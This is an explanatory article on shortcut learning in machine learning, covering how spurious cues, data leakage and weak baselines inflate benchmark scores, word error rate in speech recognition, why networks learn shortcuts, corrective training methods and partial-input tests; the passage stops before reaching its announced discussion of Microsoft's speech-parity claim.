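# Shortcut learning, inflated benchmark scores, and the claim that speech recognition reached human parity

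## What is a shortcut, and how can it inflate a benchmark score?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark for object recognition, for example, might contain fifty thousand photographs, a correct label for each, and a rule that counts how many labels a system gets right. Reproducing these labels is not useful in itself, since people have already supplied them. A lookup table could do it, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The score matters as an estimate of how well the system can recognise objects in photographs that nobody has labelled yet.

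A system can score well on a benchmark without having the ability it is meant to measure, often because the system has learned a shortcut. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues describe a neural network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could make a reasonable guess from the hospital alone, and it had learned little about pneumonia.

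The gap between score and ability matters to the public when someone uses a score to compare machines with people. In 2016 and 2017, Microsoft claimed that its speech recogniser transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. To judge such a claim, readers need to know how benchmarks work and how they can fail.

### Training data, test data and the random split

A machine-learning system learns from training data, which are example inputs paired with the right answers. A procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly agree with those answers. Success on the training data proves little, because a large enough model can memorise them, so developers hold back some examples as test data and score the model on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine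 learning depends.

Most developers shuffle the whole dataset and split it, often with 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing, as *Beyond Random Split for Assessing Statistical Model Performance* (2022) describes. Shuffling gives both parts roughly the same mix of easy and hard, common and rare examples. Statisticians call such test data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., and a plainer name for a test that uses it is an in-distribution test. This kind of test detects memorising well, because a model that has only stored its training examples will do badly on new ones.

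A test set split at random from the same collection as the training data cannot reveal that a model relies on a pattern specific to the collection rather than the task. Suppose that nearly every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass. Shuffling spreads these photographs evenly over the training and test sets, so a model that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass will score equally high on both. A picture of a cow on a beach would expose the rule, and Geirhos and colleagues report that networks do fail on such pictures.

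*Refnd* (2026), a paper on preventing overlap between training and test data, measures this effect in models that predict how strongly a peptide (a short protein) acts against microbes. With random splits, the correlation between predicted and measured potency averaged 0.60 for a simple linear model and 0.66 for a small neural network. But peptides come in families, and in one representative random split, 1,494 of the test peptides closely resembled something in the training data and only 231 did not. Under a stricter split, both correlations dropped to about 0.51, so the random splits had inflated both scores and created nearly all of the neural network's lead.

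Splitting the same dataset differently may not be enough to show how well a model will handle new data. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) deliberately made the test data unlike the training data, for example by training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Even on the worst-case splits, models often had lower error rates than on newly collected text of the same kind. Søgaard and colleagues recommend using several independently collected test sets.

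Outsiders often cannot tell how much a benchmark's training and test data overlap. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the standard collection for classifying time series such as heart traces and electricity readings. In 41 of them, the test data were not independent of the training data. Another 65 had too little documentation to check. One dataset asks a classifier to recognise hand grasps from muscle signals, but the same five people supplied both the training and test data. A high score on that dataset therefore doesn't show that the classifier would work on anyone else.

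### Stars, moons and four classes of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated a shortcut with a toy problem. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the objects were moved elsewhere, because it had learned where the objects appeared instead of what they looked like.

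At least three rules solve the original problem. One can go by the object's location, by its shape, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three give the right answer on every picture that follows the training arrangement, so no in-distribution score, however high, can favour one of them over the others. To separate them, one has to break the regularities one at a time:

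| Rule | Same arrangement as in training | Objects moved | Sizes varied at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | works | fails | works |
| White pixels | works | works | fails |
| Shape | works | works | works |

If a model still succeeds after the objects are moved, it isn't relying on their location, but it could be using either shape or pixel count. Changing the objects' size can distinguish between those two. A test that differs systematically from the training data in this way is called an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test.

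From this example Geirhos and colleagues derive four classes of decision rule, each inside the one before:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" belongs here and fails even on the training pictures, because moons have white pixels too.
2. Training solutions, which get the training pictures right. A rule that has memorised those pictures qualifies, though it fails on new ones. The usual word for this is overfitting.
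3. In-distribution solutions, which also get new pictures right as long as these come from the same source. Location, pixel count and shape are all in this class.
4. The intended solution, the rule that the people who set the problem had in mind. Here it is shape, and it goes on working when the objects move or change size.

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same distribution, but isn't the rule the model was meant to learn. Ordinary benchmark scores measure how well a model does on that kind of test data, but people read them as evidence that the model learned the intended rule.

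*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) expresses the same idea in probabilities for robots that follow instructions in words. Let T be the task in the instruction, U the visual information the robot needs to carry it out, Z an irrelevant visual cue, and A the action. During training the cue and the task go together, so knowing one helps to predict the other, and their mutual information is positive, I(T; Z) > 0. The intended policy chooses actions according to P(A | U, T). A shortcut policy follows P(A | U, Z) and largely ignores the instruction. An in-distribution test keeps the training pairs of task and cue, so the two policies look alike. An out-of-distribution test pairs an instruction with a cue that used to accompany a different one. If the robot then attempts the cue's task, this suggests that it relied on the shortcut, and the paper counts such attempts separately from other failures.

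The weak point in the definition is the word "intended", because it makes a shortcut depend on what people want the model to learn. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. If the aim is to classify birds by their own features, a model that relies on the water in the background is taking a shortcut. But the same images and labels are also consistent with the aim of classifying birds by habitat, in which case the background is the right thing to use and the bird is the distraction.

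The survey also distinguishes two sources of misleading patterns. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a perfect random sample of bird photographs would contain that link. Others come from how the data was collected, as when one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures. Better collection can remove the signature, but to break the link with water, collectors would have to deliberately look for waterbirds on land.

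A shortcut much like the signature turned up in a real benchmark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) examined two systems on PASCAL VOC 2007, a well-known image dataset. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces.) Both systems had excellent test accuracy on categories that included horses. An analysis of which pixels drove each decision found a difference that the test scores had not shown. The neural network relied on the horse and its rider, while the other system, an older type of classifier, relied mainly on a source tag that was printed on some of the photographs and happened to be correlated with horses.

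Out-of-distribution tests also need careful design. Every rule fails under some change, and a model that labels random noise hasn't made an error, because noise has no right answer. Geirhos and colleagues therefore ask for tests that have a clear shift from the training data, a well-defined intended solution, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. Choosing tests for their difficulty helps find weaknesses, but it also makes a low score a poor guide to how often a system would fail in ordinary use.

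### The rats that smelled the paint

Psychologists who study animals met this problem long before computer scientists did, and call it unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have at best crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent colour discrimination disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an essay by three of the same researchers, places the experiment at the University of Oxford. The story rests on a personal communication from the early 1990s, which its source confirmed by email in 2019, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

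The stars and moons example closely resembles an experiment by Minini and Jeffery, which the review *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* discusses. They trained rats to choose between a white square and a white triangle of equal area on a touchscreen. The triangle pointed downwards, so its lower half always had less white than the square's. The rats learned the task, but when the experimenters shifted or rotated the shapes so that this difference reversed, performance fell to chance or below, because the rats had mostly compared the lower halves.

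A shortcut shows that a test did not require an ability, but it takes a different test to find out whether the animal or machine has that ability. In an earlier experiment, Simpson and Gaffan gave rats a different scene to compare on every trial and matched the objects for area and brightness. The rats still told the objects apart, apparently by shape. Minini and Jeffery acknowledged that their own result might reflect the task rather than a limit of rat vision.

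### Word error rate

Speech recognition needs a scoring rule of its own, because a transcript is not simply right or wrong. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text. To score the result, one compares it with a reference transcript, a version that people have prepared and that the scorer treats as correct. The standard measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

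S is the number of substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), D the number of deletions (words the system missed), I the number of insertions (words it added), and N the number of words in the reference transcript. A scoring program first lines up the two texts so that the total number of errors is as small as possible. Here is an invented sentence of ten words:

| | | | | | | | | | | | |
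|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | she | said | the | train | leaves | at | nine | on | – | most | days |
| Machine | she | said | the | rain | leaves | – | nine | on | the | most | days |
| Error | | | | S | | D | | | I | | |

There is one error of each kind, so the rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30 per cent. The rate can be much higher for real conversation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example from CallHome, a collection of telephone calls mostly between friends and relatives. A recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion on a 13-word utterance, an error rate of 76.9 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because there is no limit on insertions. For example, a system that transcribes "yes" as "yes it is" makes two errors on a one-word reference, a rate of 200 per cent.

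The formula gives every word equal weight. Writing "rain" for "train" ruins the sentence above and the stray "the" does almost no harm, but each error counts for ten points. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers would generally like to weight words by importance but have not found a weighting that suits every use.

The score also depends on decisions made before any errors are counted. Scorers usually normalise both texts first, for instance by removing "um" and "uh", treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same, or spelling out numbers. If the machine had written "9" for "nine" and nobody had normalised the numbers, its error rate would have been 40 per cent, even though it had recognised the same words. The breakdown by type of error can also depend on how the two texts are lined up. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) gives a short example that the standard method can line up in eleven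 equally good ways, each with five errors. Comparing the kinds of mistakes that people and machines make therefore requires choosing one alignment.

### Five causes of an overstated score

Shortcuts are one of at least five reasons a result may look better than it should. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 surveys of evaluation problems, distinguishes faults in the measurement itself from cases where a sound measurement doesn't carry over to other data. A shortcut is mainly the second kind of problem. The horse classifier did get the test pictures right, so its score would have misled only someone who expected it to recognise horses in other pictures.

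Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data, makes a benchmark score unreliable. Liao and colleagues cite a finding that 10 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-100, a popular set of small photographs, had duplicates in the training set. In the UCR archive's Crop dataset, Swelam and colleagues found that 2,753 of the 16,800 test items had exact copies in the training set. A standard classifier got 99.2 per cent of the copied items right and 72.2 per cent of the rest, or about 77 per cent overall. A larger share of copies does not necessarily inflate the score more, though. In another dataset, PowerCons, 37 per cent of the test items were copies, but the same classifier scored 99.1 per cent on the others.

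Repeated tuning on the test set is subtler because it can inflate a score even when no test item enters the training data. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* gives the example of a researcher whose method gets 64 per cent on a test of 100 items, while a rival method gets 68. If the researcher keeps changing a setting and rerunning the test, some setting will eventually close the four-item gap by luck. In practice, this seems to be a smaller problem than the example suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Entrants could check their results on one test set repeatedly, but a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Liao and colleagues add that most such studies concern classification, so the finding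 may not extend to every kind of benchmark.

Errors in the answer key usually lower a score, because correct answers are marked wrong, but they can raise the score of a system that learned the same errors in training. Suppose transcribers habitually write "going to" where speakers say "gonna". When people and machines are compared, a recogniser trained on those transcripts will write "going to" and be marked correct, while a careful human listener who writes "gonna" will be marked wrong.

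A weak human baseline makes a machine look better by comparison without changing its score. The human baseline is the score people get on the same test, and it depends on their skill, the time they have and the instructions they are given. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a scoring guide from the US standards institute, notes that the human-made closed captions in one collection of recordings had a word error rate of 10.3 per cent. A recogniser with a rate of 9 per cent would beat those captions, but it might still make many more errors than a transcriber who could replay the tape.

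Microsoft's speech claim involves several of these causes, so it is not purely a case of shortcut learning. People have argued about the human transcribers and the choice of recordings as much as about what the recogniser learned.

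## Why do models learn shortcuts?

As the stars and moons example showed, more than one rule can fit the same training examples. If two rules have the same training error, the training data doesn't identify which one the designers intended. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. Which rule the model learns then depends on other factors, such as the design of the network, the way developers train it, or chance.

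How well a model handles altered data can depend a good deal on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the photograph collection ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the network's starting values. Their accuracy on the ordinary test was almost identical, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its score on the altered pictures.

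D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the data favour the shortcut. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The surgeons may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so even the best rule for data from the same distribution would have used the ink.

### When the shortcut is the better predictor

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that there are two equally common classes and two cues. The intended cue points to the right class 80 per cent of the time, the shortcut cue does so 95 per cent of the time, and they err independently. There are four possible cases:

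| Intended cue | Shortcut cue | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% |
| wrong | right | 0.20 × 0.95 = 19% |
| right | wrong | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% |

The best way to combine independent cues is to add their log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The log-odds are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for the intended cue and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the shortcut. Because the shortcut's log-odds are larger, the best in-distribution rule always follows the shortcut, and the intended cue affects only how confident the model should be. The table also shows that when the two cues conflict, the shortcut is right 19 times for every 4 times the intended cue is right.

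| Rule | In-distribution | Shortcut randomised | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shortcut | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Follow the intended cue | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A developer who picks the model with the highest in-distribution score will pick the one that fails when conditions change. The learning procedure is working correctly in this case, and a better one would produce a model that relies more on the shortcut.

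Researchers built the Colored MNIST dataset to study shortcut learning. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, but 25 per cent of the labels are wrong, so a rule based on shape can score at most 75 per cent. The digits are also red or green, and the colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time in one training set and 80 per cent in another. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports that a network with standard training scored 91.1 per cent on the training data but only 23.7 per cent on test data where the colour matched the label 10 per cent of the time. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.0 per cent on the test.

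### When the intended cue is perfect

Standard training often produces models that rely on shortcuts, even though in many tasks the intended cue is enough to give the right answer every time. For example, a photograph of a face normally shows the person's hair colour, so a model that has to report hair colour gains nothing from guessing by gender. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations for why models learn such shortcuts.

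One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules even where more complex ones would work as well or better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, count a cue as simpler when the boundary needed to separate the classes has fewer straight pieces. They tested the idea on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to classify a picture. Four standard image networks reached 100 per cent accuracy by using only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the pictures did not change their accuracy, while shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. One of the networks reached 95.4 per cent when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

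Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a small network with d inputs and one hidden layer of k units. One input separates the classes with a single cut, another separates them perfectly but in alternating bands, and the rest are noise. After training, the weights on the simple input are about 2/√k, while those on the banded input are at most on the order of 1/(√(dk) log d). The ratio of the simple input's weights to the banded input's grows at least as fast as √d, so with many inputs the banded one has almost no influence. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a related result and found signs of the same bias in models trained on real photographs.

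Simplicity bias can even lower the in-distribution score. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, a simple cue was right 95 per cent of the time and several complex cues were right every time. Unlike in the invented example above, the simple cue was the worse predictor, but the networks still used only that cue and so scored about 95 per cent. Once the experimenters removed that cue, the same networks reached 100 per cent.

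A cue's size can matter as well as its simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They made pictures containing a circle and a square whose colours were the two cues. When the circle was large enough relative to the square, a ResNet-18 network relied on it too much, even though the square was the better predictor. This may help explain why image networks so often use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a picture than the object does. But predictivity and availability are hard to separate completely. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label.

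Another explanation, gradient starvation, concerns what happens during training. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are, by repeatedly adjusting the weights. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the usual loss on one example is

log(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the margin, the model's output multiplied by the correct label. The margin is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. How strongly an example pulls on the model's output is given by the slope of this loss, whose size is 1/(1 + e^m). At a margin of 0 the slope is 0.5, and at a margin of 5 it is about 0.007. So once an easy shortcut has brought an example to a margin of 5, that example has about one seventy-fifth of its original pull. If this happens to most examples early on, little is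 left to drive the learning of the intended cue. The remaining exceptions are few, and as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes, the model can overfit to them.

*Gradient Starvation* proves that this happens in a simplified setting, with a very wide network and two cues whose learning is linked. Strengthening the dominant cue reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. As a remedy, the paper proposes penalising large outputs so that examples keep contributing to learning. It tests a version of this penalty on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men make up 0.85 per cent of the training data. With standard training, a network that classified hair as blond or dark was right 94.6 per cent of the time on average but only 40.4 per cent on the worst group. The penalty raised the worst-group figure to 83.2 per cent and lowered the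 average to 91.6 per cent, though this version had four settings to tune.

The third explanation concerns margins. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli, Zhang and colleagues simulated a problem with 300 inputs. One input gave the label exactly. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large and matched the label 90 per cent of the time. The other 298 were noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples got them all right, but its accuracy was below 40 per cent on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10 per cent of the time.

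The model ignored much of the perfect cue because standard training, when it can classify all the examples correctly, tends towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A shortcut ten times as large as the perfect cue needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same output. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for some examples, but with enough noise inputs the model can memorise those exceptions with small weights. Puli and colleagues prove that this solution will very probably depend more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue if the exceptions are fewer than a tenth of the examples, there are enough inputs, and the shortcut is large enough. The result can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

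This seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues, who found that linear models had little shortcut bias and that adding layers increased it. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues' artificial data contained only the two cues, with no noise inputs that a linear model could use to memorise the exceptions.

The balance of the training data can by itself affect how much a model relies on a shortcut. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes an experiment with two copies of a set of images. Researchers added a misleading cue that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other, then duplicated images in which the cue agreed. The duplicates contained nothing new, and the same boundaries still separated the classes, but the trained model relied more on the cue.

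### Do larger models and more data help?

More data helps when it includes examples on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree and the intended rule does better. In the 80/95 example, more data of the same kind would only confirm that the shortcut predicts better. Geirhos and colleagues similarly point out that systematic biases in real datasets survive even when the datasets grow by orders of magnitude.

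*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description of the data, counting both the rule and whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.2 bits per example. After 5,000 examples, the complex rule gives the shorter total description. In this theory, more data can therefore move a model from a simple shortcut to a complex intended rule. More data can also do harm if the complex rule relies on an unreliable feature of the surroundings, and limiting the data would then keep the model from learning that rule. Neural networks followed the predicted sequence in the paper's partly artificial test.

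The evidence on larger models is mixed. Greater depth increased shortcut bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, and *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites earlier work in which larger models relied more on misleading cues when those cues carried more signal than the intended ones. But D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network that its developers had first trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. It scored 55.5 per cent on the pixelated pictures, compared with 19.7 per cent for ResNet-50, and about twice as high as ResNet-50 on photographs of objects in unusual settings. Scores still varied more between copies of the larger network on these tests than on the ordinary one. Because both the network and its data were bigger, the comparison can't separate their effects.

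*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news dataset, gives an example of a more capable model doing worse. The dataset contains 21,417 genuine articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Because the genuine and fake articles came from different publishers, a classifier could separate them by house style without judging whether they were true. Verma removed the most obvious giveaways, including subject labels, the agency's name and duplicate articles. A simple linear classifier that weighted words and word pairs still scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1.

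Verma then trained on some subject categories and tested on others. The main measure was average precision, which shows how well a model ranks fake articles above genuine ones:

| Model | Random split | Different subjects | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 5.2 points |
| DistilBERT | 1.0000 | 0.8711 | 12.9 points |

DistilBERT, a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models), beat the linear classifier on the random split but lost 2.5 times as much when the subjects changed. Its average precision on the new subjects varied considerably over five training runs with different seeds, with a mean of 0.861, but was below the linear classifier's every time. A developer would have had no warning, because the validation data came from the same subjects as the training data, and DistilBERT's F1 on it was 0.9995. On the new subjects, it labelled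 almost everything fake, and its F1 fell to 0.26.

Verma attributes the result to identifiability. No publisher in the collection has both true and false articles, so training on it cannot separate a rule about truth from a rule about style, and the transformer learned the style more precisely. This is plausible, but the loss in performance can't be attributed to style alone, because the test changed topic and source together and the genuine articles still came from Reuters. The transformer also had only about 66 million parameters (adjustable weights), and Verma did not search for better training settings. The audit shows that extra capacity can make a shortcut worse, but it is weak evidence about how a much larger model would behave.

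### Training against shortcuts

If developers know what the shortcut is, they can change what training rewards. Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group of exceptions has little influence. Group-robust training divides the examples into groups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

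In the 80/95 example, a rule that uses the shortcut gets every case wrong in the groups where the shortcut points to the wrong answer. A rule that uses the intended cue is right 80 per cent of the time in every group, so it scores better under this objective.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested the method, known as group DRO, on three datasets. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. CelebA is the hair-colour task. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

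At first the method did little on two of the three datasets. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which leaves the worst group with nearly zero training loss and the new objective with nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to keep the network from fitting the data so closely, for instance by stopping training early. The table compares accuracy after ordinary full-length training with accuracy after group DRO and early stopping:

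| Dataset | Standard, average | Standard, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy on the worst groups rose substantially, while average accuracy fell by one to four points. Early stopping was not enough without the new objective. On Waterbirds, standard training with early stopping got only 6.7 per cent of the worst group right.

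A method that needs less computation builds on the finding that a network may learn the intended cue but make little use of it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way on their version of Waterbirds. It got 73.8 per cent of the worst group right. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network got 93.7 per cent right, close to the 95.5 per cent of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network could recognise the birds, but its final layer, which combines the features from earlier layers, gave too much weight to the background.

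Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the earlier layers and retrained only the last one, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. This matched or beat methods that need more computation on standard tests. It also partly revises the account of simplicity bias, because on two-part pictures like Shah and colleagues', some networks that misclassified the entire worst group still carried usable information about the complex half. Retraining recovered less of this information when the simple cue matched the label perfectly in training and the other half was as complex as a car or a truck. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, 2024) note that a network can discard useful information before the last layer, and they got better results by retraining on features from all the layers.

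Retraining works mainly because of the balanced data. Earlier studies found some benefit even when the retraining set seemed as unbalanced as the original one. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) traced such gains to hidden improvements in group balance. When the balance really was the same, retraining gave no improvement over standard training.

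Balanced data is often hard to get. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several correction methods on image tasks with little data and very strong shortcuts, conditions they consider realistic for medicine. Many of the methods needed group labels, which are rarely available, and an automated tool for finding the groups struggled when images that didn't fit the shortcut were very rare. There were also too few of these images to choose training settings reliably. The most consistent method added altered images to the training data to break the link between shortcut and label. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that multiple shortcuts make the problem worse, because each additional one divides the data into still smaller groups.

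Whether these methods help the largest pretrained models is much less clear. Kirichenko and colleagues reduced the reliance of large ImageNet models on background and texture, but Hill and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and BERT-Base, which are small by 2026 standards. *$A^2$* (2026), which studies vision transformers, argues that reweighting and retraining act only after the shortcut has entered the model's internal features, and proposes changing the input instead. Group-robust training and balanced retraining also require someone to have identified the shortcut, or at least the examples on which it fails, which is difficult for a language model trained on a large share of the internet.

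## How can one tell that a score rests on a shortcut?

A shortcut works on the ordinary test, so the score on that test cannot reveal it. To find one, researchers remove part of each test item, alter the items so that the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, collect test data from another source, or inspect what the model's decisions depend on.

For cases where the evidence is unclear, Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who advised in 1903 against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. In their version, nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains its score equally well. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability. The rule is sensible for interpreting a score, but some of the experiments below show that a model can have an ability its benchmark never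 required.

### Partial-input baselines

If a model can answer a question about a photograph without seeing the photograph, a correct answer is poor evidence that it can see. A partial-input baseline measures how often this happens. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose which part of each item to keep.
2. Delete the rest from every training and test item.
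3. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.
4. Score it on the reduced test set.

A score well above chance means that the remaining part gives away some of the answers.

Many questions in VQA, the first large dataset for visual question answering, could be answered without the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a ..." was 87 per cent accurate, without using the image or the rest of the question. The question writers could see the photographs, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when there was one. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41 per cent of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39 per cent of those beginning "How many". Over the whole dataset, a model given only the questions scored 48.2 per cent, while the winner of the 2016 VQA competition, which also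 used the images, scored 60.4 per cent.

Natural language inference, the task of the MultiNLI dataset, has a similar history. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the label is entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0 per cent right on SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, and 53.9 per cent on MultiNLI (or MNLI), which covers more kinds of text. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35 per cent on either.

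The clues came from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to write one sentence for each label. They often made a contradiction by adding a negative word, and a neutral sentence by adding a purpose. The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged another habit with an example that turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". Both words became strong signs of entailment in the finished dataset. Using language models as writers doesn't solve the problem, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on data written by language models.

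Partial-input baselines still expose weak benchmarks. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, examined LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on it. They built a small model, or probe, that cannot read. LIBERO draws its instructions from a fixed public list, so the probe received a code for each task in place of the words. The table compares its success rates with those of OpenVLA, a widely cited model that does read the instructions, and with the best published results:

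| LIBERO tasks | Probe (0.09 billion parameters) | OpenVLA (7 billion) | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 53.7% | 98.8% |

The probe knew which task it had to do, but it could not have followed an instruction that was missing from the list. Jiang and colleagues also tuned it separately for each group of tasks and reported the best of several saved versions, which probably helped it a little. Even so, a model with no grasp of language came within a point of the best result on three of the four groups. On RoboCasa, a kitchen benchmark with much more varied scenes, the same kind of probe scored 18.8 per cent, while the best published result was 79.2 per cent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a high score on LIBERO is not in itself evidence of general skill, though the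 systems at the top of the table may still have that skill.

A dataset can contain a shortcut even when a partial-input baseline, a model that sees only part of each example, fails on it. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding a code letter to each premise and each hypothesis in SNLI. The two letters together determined the label, but neither letter alone gave any information about it. A model that saw both sentences could therefore score 100 per cent without understanding either.

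They found a milder version of the same thing in the real SNLI. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, got 70.1 per cent right from the hypotheses alone and 74.6 per cent when it also saw the last noun of the premise. With that one extra word, the model solved about 15 per cent of the items that had seemed free of clues, even though the word would usually be useless to a human reader.

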